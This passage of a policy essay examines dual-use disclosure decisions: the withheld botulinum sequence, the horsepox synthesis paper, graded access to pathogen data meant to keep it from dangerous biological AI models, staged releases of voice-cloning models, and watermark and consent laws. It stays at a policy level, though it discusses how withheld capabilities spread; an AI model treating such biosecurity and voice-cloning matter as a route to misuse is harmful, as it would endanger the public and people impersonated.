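The pause postponed research without ending it. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) recounts that similar papers appeared after the pause ended and that editors again had to decide what to do with them. The record does not show whether the pause prevented an accident during that year or delayed a useful discovery. American funding rules, including a government pause in 2014, later took over part of the earlier pause's role.

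### A withheld toxin sequence and a recreated virus

In 2013, researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They left the genetic sequence out of their papers because it might have helped someone obtain the toxin. The journal allowed this because no treatment existed, which in theory made this a good case for withholding.

But defenders also needed the sequence to develop a treatment, and withholding it limited how many groups could try. Other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium and found that an existing antitoxin worked after all. A draft genome of the strain appeared in late 2014, about a year after the original papers. Withholding the sequence probably prolonged a false alarm, and nobody has identified an attack that it prevented. The researchers could not have known in advance that the alarm was false,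 but they could have found out sooner by giving samples to trusted laboratories before announcing the result.

Lewis and colleagues quote the microbiologist Paul Keim's warning that impeding competitors for personal or commercial motives is unethical. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether researchers who withhold data are protecting the public or their own lead, which is a reason to have someone other than the researchers review the decision.

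The horsepox case involved private money and much looser control. In 2016, researchers at the University of Alberta told a WHO committee on smallpox research that they had made horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct. They said it took six months and $100,000 (Berger, 2024). Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a new smallpox vaccine, funded the work. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but making it could help someone recreate smallpox. Inglesby (2018) estimates in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and almost nobody is immune to it now.

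Several bodies reviewed parts of the project, but it is unclear whether any of them weighed the risk that others would use the method for smallpox. University safety officers approved the laboratory work. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans say they also took legal advice and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Evans sat on the WHO committee, but according to Inglesby he did not seek its approval, and the committee learned of the work only after he had finished. Noyce and Evans reply that they had informed the WHO of their research interests. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, blames a gap in American oversight for letting a private company sponsor such research without proper review.

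Two journals then refused the paper, which displaced it to a third. *Science* declined it, partly because of the work a dual-use review would have involved, and *Nature Communications* also turned it down. Scientists and public-health experts wrote to the publisher of *PLOS ONE* asking it not to publish the paper. After an internal committee reviewed it, the journal published it on 19 January 2018. Inglesby observes that a paper rejected by many journals can still be published if one accepts it.

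Commentators disagree about how much the paper helped potential attackers. Thiel, the paper's academic editor, saw no major change in the likelihood that someone would recreate smallpox (*Synthetic viruses*, 2018). DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall expected such work to remain difficult even after publication (*Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, 2017). Noyce and Evans argue that talented scientists did not need their instructions, and that published methods leave out details familiar to experts.

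Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who also sat on the WHO committee, disagreed, saying the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". His view deserves weight because his strong skills in a neighbouring field may put him in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

The benefits to defenders looked small. Koblentz found that safer smallpox vaccines already existed and that the American government, the only likely large customer, did not want to pay for another type. Inglesby reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared its own horsepox strain, so the researchers may not have needed to make the virus at all. They also could have tested a vaccine without publishing the method. The security case for publishing the paper in full was therefore weak, even if it helped attackers only a little.

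*Science* first reported on the horsepox work in July 2017, six months before the paper was published (Kupferschmidt, 2018, *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper*). *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) argues that the published methods led to media coverage that spelled out their implications for a wide audience. Critics also contributed to that coverage, because their warnings about smallpox had to mention it.

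### What publicity and the absence of attacks can show

The disputes over the H5N1, horsepox and milk supply papers probably spread the basic ideas further than the papers alone would have. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can reveal to potential attackers which methods experts fear most. They cite two cases in which public concern about biological weapons seems to have encouraged people to seek them. Japan started a programme after Western countries renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, and al-Qaeda started one after hearing American worries about bioterrorism.

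Those examples concern biological weapons in general, so they cannot show the effect of a particular news story. The damage from publicity also depends on which part of the work is hard. If an experiment is easy once someone has thought of it, the headline may be the most dangerous part, but publicity matters less when the method is the main obstacle. Scientists had already made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, so the idea of making a virus this way was not new in 2018. The horsepox paper added a worked method for a much larger virus.

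Nobody is known to have used any of these results in an attack. It is tempting to conclude that publishing them was safe, but a simple calculation shows how little the record can prove. Suppose that the mousepox paper created a fixed yearly probability *q* of an attack. The probability of no attack in the 25 years since then would be

(1 − *q*)^25.

If *q* were 10%, the chance of a record with no attacks would be only 7%. At 5% it would be 28%, and at 1% it would be 78%. The absence of attacks is therefore good evidence against a 10% yearly risk but almost no evidence against a 1% risk. For an attack that would kill a million people, a 1% yearly risk still means an average of 10,000 deaths a year.

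The same record cannot show that secrecy worked, because no known attack followed either the paper with the missing toxin sequence or the papers that journals printed in full. Attackers may lack the necessary skills, prefer simpler weapons or have no interest in disease. A secret government programme could also use a paper without outsiders finding out. Evidence of attempts, such as a paper found among a suspect's documents or an attempted order for the materials it describes, would be more useful than a count of attacks.

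### From printing or suppressing to graded access

The H5N1 board tried to create an option between full publication and none, but only after the experiments were over. At the 2025 workshop, Imperiale said that publication was "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous work. He also warned that authors who find one journal too strict may submit to others until one accepts, as happened with the horsepox paper.

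Some institutions now try to make publication decisions earlier. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for research at RAND, an American research organisation. Reviewers assess each project before, during and after the research. They score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales and use the scores to place the project in one of four risk categories. A high-risk project may continue with limits on what the researchers publish, while an extreme-risk project may have to stop.

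Graded access also requires someone to check applicants and keep the withheld material secure. A study of DNA-order screening used such an arrangement in 2025. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad told the workshop that the technology could be relatively easy and that the harder question was who should be responsible. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was more doubtful, saying that some tools, such as a system for designing biological molecules, are hard to release in part.

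*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposed five levels of access to new pathogen data, to keep certain data away from people who could use it to train a dangerous biological AI model. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of such controls.

| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most biological data | Open |
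| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure computing system |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure computing system |

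At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to the data instead of downloading it. The secure system would run the code, and staff could check the results before releasing them. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

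The proposal addresses several failures in the earlier cases. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with the authority that was missing in 2012. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, long before they submitted results to a journal. The rules would also cover privately funded work, which could have brought a project like the horsepox synthesis under review if it had taken place in the United States. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

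*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a serious objection. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before they knew it would cause a pandemic. Vaccine developers soon used that genome and studies of how the virus enters cells. The proposed rules might have restricted some of those studies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but an expert panel might have had to recognise this one before it looked significant. An exception would help most if it took effect automatically when a new human disease appeared.

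Critics also disagree about how much data to restrict. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considers keeping large amounts of data out of AI training impractical and expects it to hinder research. The 2026 proposal leaves most biological data open, but its level 1 covers much ordinary virology. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports graded access but considers it an open question how broad the restrictions should be. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established which data matter most. They assume that measurements of what viruses do are especially useful for training dangerous models, but some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function.

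The rules would cover only new data. People could still use existing virus data to retrain open models whose developers had left it out, as other scientists did with the genome model that Pannu and colleagues describe. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that such filtering works but may not survive further training.

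Graded access would not stop every insider. A researcher like Ivins might pass the checks, although records of what he had used could help investigators trace him afterwards. American rules also would not bind laboratories in other countries. A laboratory abroad could post the same kind of data openly, and people refused access in the United States could download it. Bloomfield and colleagues want other leading countries to adopt similar rules because data moves so easily across borders.

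## Release decisions for speech models, case by case

Speech developers have usually published their methods and withheld the trained weights, whereas the disputes in biology were about whether to publish a method. A competent team with enough recordings and computing power could therefore rebuild a withheld speech model. Release dates show roughly how long that took, because the public gained a withheld ability as soon as anyone offered a comparable model.

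### VALL-E, Voicebox and VALL-E 2

Microsoft announced VALL-E in January 2023. After training on 60,000 hours of English speech, the model could copy a voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft published a paper and sound samples but no code or weights. Its researchers warned that someone could use such a model to impersonate a particular speaker or fool a voice-identification system. They thought any version for real-world use should include a way to confirm that speakers approve the use of their voices.

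ElevenLabs, then a small startup, opened its cloning service to the public in the same month. People who wanted to run a model themselves could already use Tortoise, though it was slow and worked best with several clips of the speaker. James Betker had published its weights in 2022. Independent developers built their own version of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual follow-up to VALL-E, from the company's published description and released the weights in August 2023.

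Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023. The model could clone a voice from two seconds of speech, remove noise from a recording, and replace a misspoken word. In Meta's tests, speech-recognition software got 1.9% of Voicebox's words wrong, compared with 5.9% of VALL-E's. Meta published the paper but withheld the model and the code, citing "potential risks of misuse". Three months later, the German startup Coqui published the weights of XTTS, which cloned a voice from a few seconds of audio.

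In June 2024 Microsoft announced VALL-E 2 and reported that its speech matched human recordings on two standard test sets. The company called it purely a research project and had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. In October 2024 a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University published the weights of F5-TTS, a voice-cloning model trained, like Voicebox, to fill gaps in recorded speech.

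Outsiders could never test the three withheld models, so nobody can say exactly when a public model first matched them. The developers' own scores are based on different recordings and scoring software from those used for later models.

### Voice Engine and its successor

OpenAI's Voice Engine was widely used before most people had heard of it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and six preset voices for software developers from that November. OpenAI made each preset voice from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. Users outside OpenAI could not supply reference recordings of their own.

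OpenAI also warned senior policymakers before it announced the model publicly. From the summer of 2023, it showed them what the model could do and discussed the risks. Late that year, it began private tests of custom voices with a small group of partners, and on 29 March 2024 it announced the preview. OpenAI said that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year.

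The partners had to accept several conditions:

- They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right.
- The original speaker had to give explicit and informed consent.
- Listeners had to be told clearly that the voice was AI-generated.
- Partners could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

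The last condition excluded anonymous users, but it also excluded people who wanted a copy of their own voice and had no link to a partner. Doctors at one partner, the Lifespan health system, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. A patient elsewhere with the same illness could not sign up directly.

OpenAI said that any broad release of this technology should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices that sounded too much like prominent people.

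OpenAI was slow to widen access to Voice Engine. In June 2024 it described the model as "not widely available yet" and announced that GPT-4o, a newer model that could speak directly, would use only preset voices. It released more audio models in March 2025, but The Decoder reported that developers still could not clone voices with them and that GPT-4o's abilities appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing our next generation audio models* that it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices.

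By the end of 2025, a successor was available to some businesses. On 22 December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a feature called Custom Voices, which implies that some customers already had it. OpenAI still limited it to "eligible customers" for safety reasons. In September 2026, the company added custom voices to its newest speech model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

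Under OpenAI's terms in October 2026, a business that wants to clone a voice must first apply through the company's sales team. The speaker then records a set consent statement, and OpenAI checks that the voice matches the sample to be cloned. An organisation can create up to 20 voices. OpenAI's instructions do not mention a no-go list of voices, though the company could keep one without disclosing it.

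On 16 October 2026 OpenAI gave all its API customers access to a different tool, which creates a new voice from a written description. It requires no consent recording and allows each organisation up to 100 voices. Users may not ask it to imitate a named person. OpenAI thus reserves its strictest rules for voices made from a recording, which are the most likely to copy someone.

OpenAI never released Voice Engine to the public. Its successor reached approved businesses within 21 months of the preview, about three years after OpenAI first developed Voice Engine. Ordinary customers still could not clone a voice with OpenAI's tools 31 months after the preview.

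### ElevenLabs

When ElevenLabs opened its test version in January 2023, it let anyone with a free account upload a recording and clone the voice. By the end of the month, users of the message board 4chan were sharing clips in which celebrities seemed to make racist or violent statements. In one, a copy of the actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*.

On 30 January the company acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and asked the public for ideas. It suggested checking users' identity or payment details, having them read a text aloud to show the voice was theirs, or reviewing every cloning request by hand. Within days it decided to limit cloning to paying customers, because free, anonymous accounts had produced almost all the malicious clips. It said it could already trace any clip to the account that made it.

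| Date | Safeguard | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Cloning only for paying customers | A subscription cost as little as $5 a month |
| June 2023 | Public tool for recognising ElevenLabs audio | It works only after someone has made the clip |
| During 2023 | Live reading by the speaker for the most accurate clones | Quick clones from a short recording did not require it |
| Early 2024 | Block on cloning candidates in some major elections | It protects only the people on the list |

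Requiring payment for voice cloning cost ElevenLabs little and brought in revenue. Abuse became less anonymous but remained cheap. The fake Biden call came about a year after the requirement was introduced, and ElevenLabs then suspended the account responsible.

OpenAI's early partners had agreed to strict terms and had reputations to protect, so their tests could show what the model was good for but revealed little about how people would abuse it. ElevenLabs found out within weeks who was abusing its service and which accounts they used, but the abuse harmed the people whose voices appeared in the clips. A developer that wants to learn about misuse from a staged release needs to include some users it has little reason to trust, or hire testers who will behave like them.

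### VibeVoice

Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 private in 2024 but released VibeVoice, a model that can clone voices, on 25 August 2025 (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers, which makes it suitable for podcasts. Microsoft used the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software.

The release lasted ten days at most. vibevoice-community (2025), a volunteer project, dates its backup to 4 September and says Microsoft had removed the code and models by then. On 5 September Microsoft restored its page without the code and said it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not describe these uses, so outsiders cannot judge whether the misuse involved cloned voices or how serious it was.

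The volunteers could post a backup after the removal because someone had already saved the files. Microsoft had little legal basis to object, since its licence allowed redistribution. The volunteer project offers the original code and links to the weights of both main versions, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It leaves voice cloning on by default.

The copy has also become more capable than the original, because the volunteers added training code that lets users adapt the model to a new language or a particular voice. Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice prompted the project, and Microsoft cannot update or restrict the version people get from it.

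Microsoft's recall was incomplete even on its own page, which in 2026 still linked to the weights of the smaller version. The page no longer listed the larger version and marked the online demonstration as disabled. Someone who wanted to clone a voice could therefore download weights through Microsoft's page and get the code to run them from the volunteers.

The recall may still have discouraged some casual users, who might have given up when they found the official code missing or been wary of files from strangers. Neither Microsoft nor the volunteers have published figures showing how many people it stopped or whether misuse fell after 5 September.

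Microsoft was more careful with its next speech model. On 3 December 2025 it released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller version that starts speaking in about 0.3 seconds. That speed would help an impostor on a live call, but this version speaks only in voices that Microsoft supplies as ready-made files. Microsoft removed the parts needed for cloning before publishing the weights. The volunteers added support for the model within a day and confirm that it cannot clone voices.

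Leaving out a component before release therefore worked better than recalling a complete model, because nobody outside Microsoft had the missing parts. This protection may not last, since someone could try to add cloning with a little extra training, as one team did with a video-and-sound generator. Most uses wouldn't require that, because the earlier VibeVoice already clones voices.

### Releases in 2026

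By 2026 the public could choose among several downloadable cloning models and several hosted ones, and their developers had made very different choices.

| Model or service | What outsiders get | Condition on cloning |
|---|---|---|
| ZONOS3-Mini | Weights and training code | None that the developer can enforce |
| AudioCALM | Weights, under a planned research licence | The licence bans cloning without consent |
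| Voxtral TTS | Weights with preset voices | Custom voices only on Mistral's platform |
| Alania-2 | Hosted service | A statement of consent, plus a live reading for the closest clones |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | Hosted service | A recorded statement that must match the sample |
| GPT-Live-1 | Hosted service, with cloning for approved customers | A recorded statement that must match the sample |
| xAI Custom Voices | Hosted service in most of the United States | No consent recording in the published instructions |

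*AudioCALM* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model for speech, music and other sounds, built by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Alibaba. The model clones a voice from a three-second recording. The team planned to release the weights under a research-only licence that prohibits cloning voices without consent, impersonating identified people, and using the model for fraud, harassment or surveillance.

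Liu and colleagues accept that a licence will not stop a determined misuser. They consider other researchers' work on detecting synthetic audio and tracking its origin necessary as well. A licence could still matter to a company or university with something to lose in court. It also gives the developer grounds to ask a website to take down a copy that breaks the terms. Microsoft lacked those grounds with VibeVoice.

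Releasing AudioCALM would give attackers little that they don't already have. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, CosyVoice 3.0, an open model from 2025, matched speakers' voices slightly better than AudioCALM did (0.697 against 0.668 on one set of recordings). They justify their model by its uses in assistive devices, music and sound design, and research. By Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison, those benefits do not need to be very large, because the release gives attackers so little.

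Withholding Alania-2 has a similarly small effect. Saygili and colleagues give no reason for keeping its weights private. VoxCPM2, the public model that generated most of its training audio, also speaks Turkish. In their tests, VoxCPM2 sounded more natural than Alania-2 and was better at cloning a voice from an English recording. An impostor who wants a Turkish clone can download VoxCPM2 instead.

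The same team did publish Antalia-2 Mini, a much smaller Turkish model with one fixed voice and no cloning. It also published 3,411 hours of synthetic speech, all in invented voices. Like Mistral and Microsoft, the team shared what people need for ordinary speech generation and withheld its own means of copying a particular person's voice.

Among the hosted services, Google's comes closest to what OpenAI recommended in 2024. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reports that Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS on 23 September 2026. To clone a voice, it requires a 30-second sample and a spoken statement of consent from the voice's owner, and it checks that the voices in the two recordings match. Google watermarks every clip and attaches a signed record of origin to cloned voices. OpenAI began adding the same type of watermark to GPT-Live audio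 on 31 July, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026).

xAI asks for less. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, a user can upload a clip of up to 120 seconds and use the cloned voice immediately. Its web console offers up to 30 cloned voices for free. The instructions do not ask for proof that the speaker agreed, although the console may ask for something they leave out. If it does not, a person whom Google or OpenAI refuses could turn to another large hosted service without having to install anything.

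### Caution and commercial interest

A company that keeps a voice-cloning model private also keeps it from competitors, so the decision can serve both safety and profit. The company's other releases and sales at the time sometimes help to distinguish these motives.

Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice, looks like caution. In the same month, Meta published the weights of MusicGen, a model that generates music, so it was evidently willing to give away valuable audio research. It may also have feared bad publicity over Voicebox, but that fear would itself have come from the risk of misuse.

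OpenAI gave up revenue by keeping custom voices from most customers while ElevenLabs was selling them. That is fairly good evidence of caution, though concern about lawsuits may have contributed. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's preset voices after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like hers. A company that let customers upload anyone's voice could expect many more such complaints.

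While Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2, it was selling approved customers a cloning service called personal voice, which required a recorded statement from the speaker. Microsoft was clearly willing to offer voice cloning, but it wanted to know who was using it and to be paid. A year later it released VibeVoice for free, which fits neither aim. The most likely explanation is that different teams made different decisions.

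Mistral's motives for leaving the encoder out of the public Voxtral are harder to identify, because either caution or commercial interest alone could explain the decision. The motives of Saygili and colleagues are unclear for the same reason, since their employer, PatientDesk AI, sells access to Alania-2.

If customers can get around a restriction by paying more, it may serve sales more than safety. OpenAI requires the consent recording from every customer it allows to clone a voice. At xAI, anyone with console access can create a voice by hand, but only customers with an enterprise contract can automate voice creation. xAI does learn who the customer is from the contract, which has some safety value. But everyone else can still create voices by hand for free, so the contract requirement probably has more to do with sales.

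Law also affects these decisions. xAI offers Custom Voices only in the United States and excludes Illinois, where people can sue companies that collect their voiceprints without permission. xAI does not explain the exclusion, but the most likely reason is the risk of lawsuits.

### How long withholding delayed public access

When a developer withholds a model, the resulting delay runs from the date it would otherwise have released the model to the date the public could get something comparable. Nobody knows for certain when a developer would have released a withheld model, so the estimates below assume it would have done so on the day it announced the model.

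| Withheld model | Announced | Comparable hosted service | Comparable downloadable model | Estimated delay for downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | ElevenLabs, the same month | Rebuilt VALL-E X, August 2023 | 7 months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Already available | XTTS, September 2023 | 3 months |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | Already available | XTTS, already available | None |
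| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | Already available | F5-TTS, October 2024 | 4 months |

Withholding these models caused almost no delay for people willing to use a hosted service, and a delay of zero to seven months for people who wanted a private copy that no company monitored.

These figures depend heavily on which models count as comparable. Tortoise was already available when VALL-E was announced, so people satisfied with Tortoise did not have to wait. Anyone who wanted a model that worked like Voicebox had to wait for F5-TTS, which came out 16 months after Meta's announcement. The shorter estimates are probably closer to the truth for fraud, because a fraudster needs to convince only one worried person over the phone. The longer ones fit uses in which listeners hear the clip in high quality and can replay it, such as a fake recording of a politician.

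The delay OpenAI gained by withholding Voice Engine depends on the starting date. OpenAI had the model in late 2022, before ElevenLabs opened. If it had published the weights then, a good downloadable model would have been available eight to ten months before the rebuilt VALL-E X appeared. Most of the delay came before the public knew that Voice Engine existed. By the time OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back, the public could get the same ability elsewhere.

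The developers could have gained more time by withholding their papers as well as their weights. The teams behind VALL-E X's public version and F5-TTS both built on published descriptions of models that the public could not use. Withholding the papers would probably have slowed them, but it would also have kept the research from people working on detection and assistive speech. It would not have stopped ElevenLabs, which opened its service the same month Microsoft's first paper appeared and so must have developed its technology independently.

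## Consent and watermark laws for synthetic speech: what they require and whom they bind

A developer that requires consent or adds a watermark binds only its own customers. A law can impose the same conditions on many suppliers at once, so someone refused by one service has fewer alternatives. The number of alternatives that remain depends on whom the law covers.

Some laws on synthetic speech bind whoever builds or offers a cloning system, some bind whoever publishes a cloned recording or plays it to someone, and some bind both groups. The duties on builders and suppliers apply before anyone has misused the system. A law's wording shows which suppliers and users it leaves out, and so where misuse could move, but not how many people obey it.

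### Marking under the EU AI Act

The broadest marking rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and on deployers, who use those systems professionally.

A provider must mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. If the system talks directly to people, as an automated telephone agent does, the provider must also design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI. A deployer must tell listeners when a recording is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content that resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely seem authentic. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark for this, because people must be able to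 notice the disclosure without special tools.

These duties apply whether or not the speaker agreed. A company could mark and label a clone of a stranger's voice, comply fully with Article 50, and still break another law. The AI Act requires consent in only one narrow area. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

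The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus extended providers' deadline for marking their output to 2 December, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August. It did not postpone the duties to disclose deepfakes and to identify a telephone agent as AI. Nobody has to mark recordings made before August.

The gaps in these laws matter more for displacement than their dates do. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), open-source systems have the same duties as any other, but a model on its own does not count as a system. A developer that publishes only the weights of a speech model therefore has no duty to mark anything, though the Commission encourages it to build marking in. Someone who turns those weights into an app and offers it to Europeans becomes a provider and must mark what the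 app produces. A release that includes a working program might also count as a system, so whether a developer has a duty to mark could depend on what it publishes with the weights.

The Act also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media, so a teenager who posts a fake recording of a teacher has no duty under the Act to label it. Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so a full-time fraudster would in principle have to disclose that his calls are fake. Fraudsters will not comply, and the duty will mostly affect advertisers, broadcasters and other organisations that publish under their own names. The provider of the tool must mark the audio whether the user is a professional or not.

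Foreign suppliers have the same duties if they offer a system in the EU or if people use its output there. But incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU does not by itself bind a foreign provider that has never offered its system there. xAI sells its cloning feature only in the United States, so it could have a good argument that a clip someone else sends to Europe does not bring the feature under Article 50. A foreign deployer has a weaker argument, because if an advertiser outside the EU posts a deepfake on the open internet, the Commission treats that as foreseeing an audience in the EU.

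A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A startup with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Many voice-cloning companies are small, so their maximum fine is well below €15 million.

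### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), written by independent experts, gives more specific instructions. Companies that sign the code are asked to mark audio twice, with digitally signed information attached to the file and with a watermark in the sound itself. The watermark serves as a backup because the attached information is easily lost when someone converts or re-records the file. It should survive compression, changes of speed and pitch, and re-recording from a loudspeaker, but whether existing watermarks can do this has to be tested.

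Signatories must also offer a free detector. Detectors now usually recognise only their own company's marks, so a bank with a suspicious recording might have to try dozens. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is a public signal in the audio identifying which detector to use.

Bontcheva and colleagues ask deployers to start an audio-only deepfake with a short spoken disclaimer. Deployers should repeat it where appropriate in long recordings and live broadcasts, because people may tune in late or hear only a clip.

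The code requires much less of open releases. Signatories must normally forbid users from removing the attached information, but a developer releasing under an open-source licence only has to say in its documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee what happens downstream.

Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey Article 50 and show compliance by other means. The European Commission counted 103 signatories to the part for providers on 18 November 2026, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Resemble.ai, which sells voice cloning.

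The code does little to make synthetic speech traceable. It encourages but does not require companies to record the system's name and the time of creation, and it expressly excludes any general commitment to log what users do. An investigator who finds an EU-compliant mark in a threatening voicemail may learn which company's system made it, but not which account was used.

### Marking in California and China

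California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is accessible in California and has more than a million monthly users. The provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it. The disclosure must include the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The European code requires less. The identifier could be traced to an account if the company keeps the matching records. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million.

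The threshold leaves out small services but does not distinguish between domestic and foreign providers.

AB 853, a 2025 amendment, moved the start date from January to August 2026. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) note in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that this brought California into line with the EU. The amendment also goes further than Article 50 in regulating open weights. From January 2027, websites that offer model weights or source code for download may not knowingly provide a generative system that fails to add the required disclosures. Model-sharing sites would then have a reason to refuse voice-cloning models that don't watermark their output. People could still download such a model from a site that ignores the California law, or delete the watermarking code from a compliant one.

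The original Act also covers altered copies. A provider that learns a licensee has removed the ability to add disclosures must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This makes sense for a business customer with a contract, but it would achieve little with a model like VibeVoice, which volunteers kept online after Microsoft withdrew it.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require both a label that people notice and one that software reads. For audio, a service must add a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between, or show a notice in the interface. The accompanying national standard defines the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The file's metadata must name the provider and include a content number. The measures encourage watermarks in the sound itself but do not require them, so re-recording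 a clip can remove the software-readable label.

The measures also bind people whom European and Californian marking rules do not cover. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a Chinese platform, including a private individual, must declare it. The platform must check files for hidden labels and warn its users about content that seems to be synthetic. A service may give a user a file without the audible label on request if it explains that the user is now responsible for labelling and keeps a record of the request for at least six months, which lets investigators find out who asked for the file.

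China's measures set no fines, so regulators rely on the penalties in other laws. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and the authorities can have a foreign service blocked there. A developer that only publishes model weights does not have to add marks to them, but a user who posts the resulting audio still has to declare it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, China's earlier rules on synthetic media were already more directive than Western ones, but enforcement was uneven.

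### Laws on consent

The ELVIS Act, in force in Tennessee since July 2024, protects a person's voice, whether real or simulated. It applies to anyone who knowingly publishes someone's voice without permission, and to anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The person copied can sue for damages and for a court order to stop, and a violation can also be a misdemeanor.

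How far this applies to open weights depends on the words "main purpose". The developer of a general cloning model can point to uses such as audiobooks, dubbing and helping patients who have lost their speech, but someone who publishes a small add-on trained to imitate one famous singer can't. The Act therefore applies mostly to the most targeted tools, even though general models can imitate the same singer from a ten-second clip. A foreign developer could also be liable, but a Tennessee court would need jurisdiction over it and a way to collect.

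The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. The version introduced in April 2025 would let people take legal action against those who publish an unauthorised digital replica and against products designed mainly to make replicas of specific people. Online platforms would have to remove replicas after a complaint, and damages would start at $5,000. The bill apparently had not become law by September 2026, when *Is This Real?*, an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein, traced liability for AI impersonation to state laws and existing intellectual property law. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

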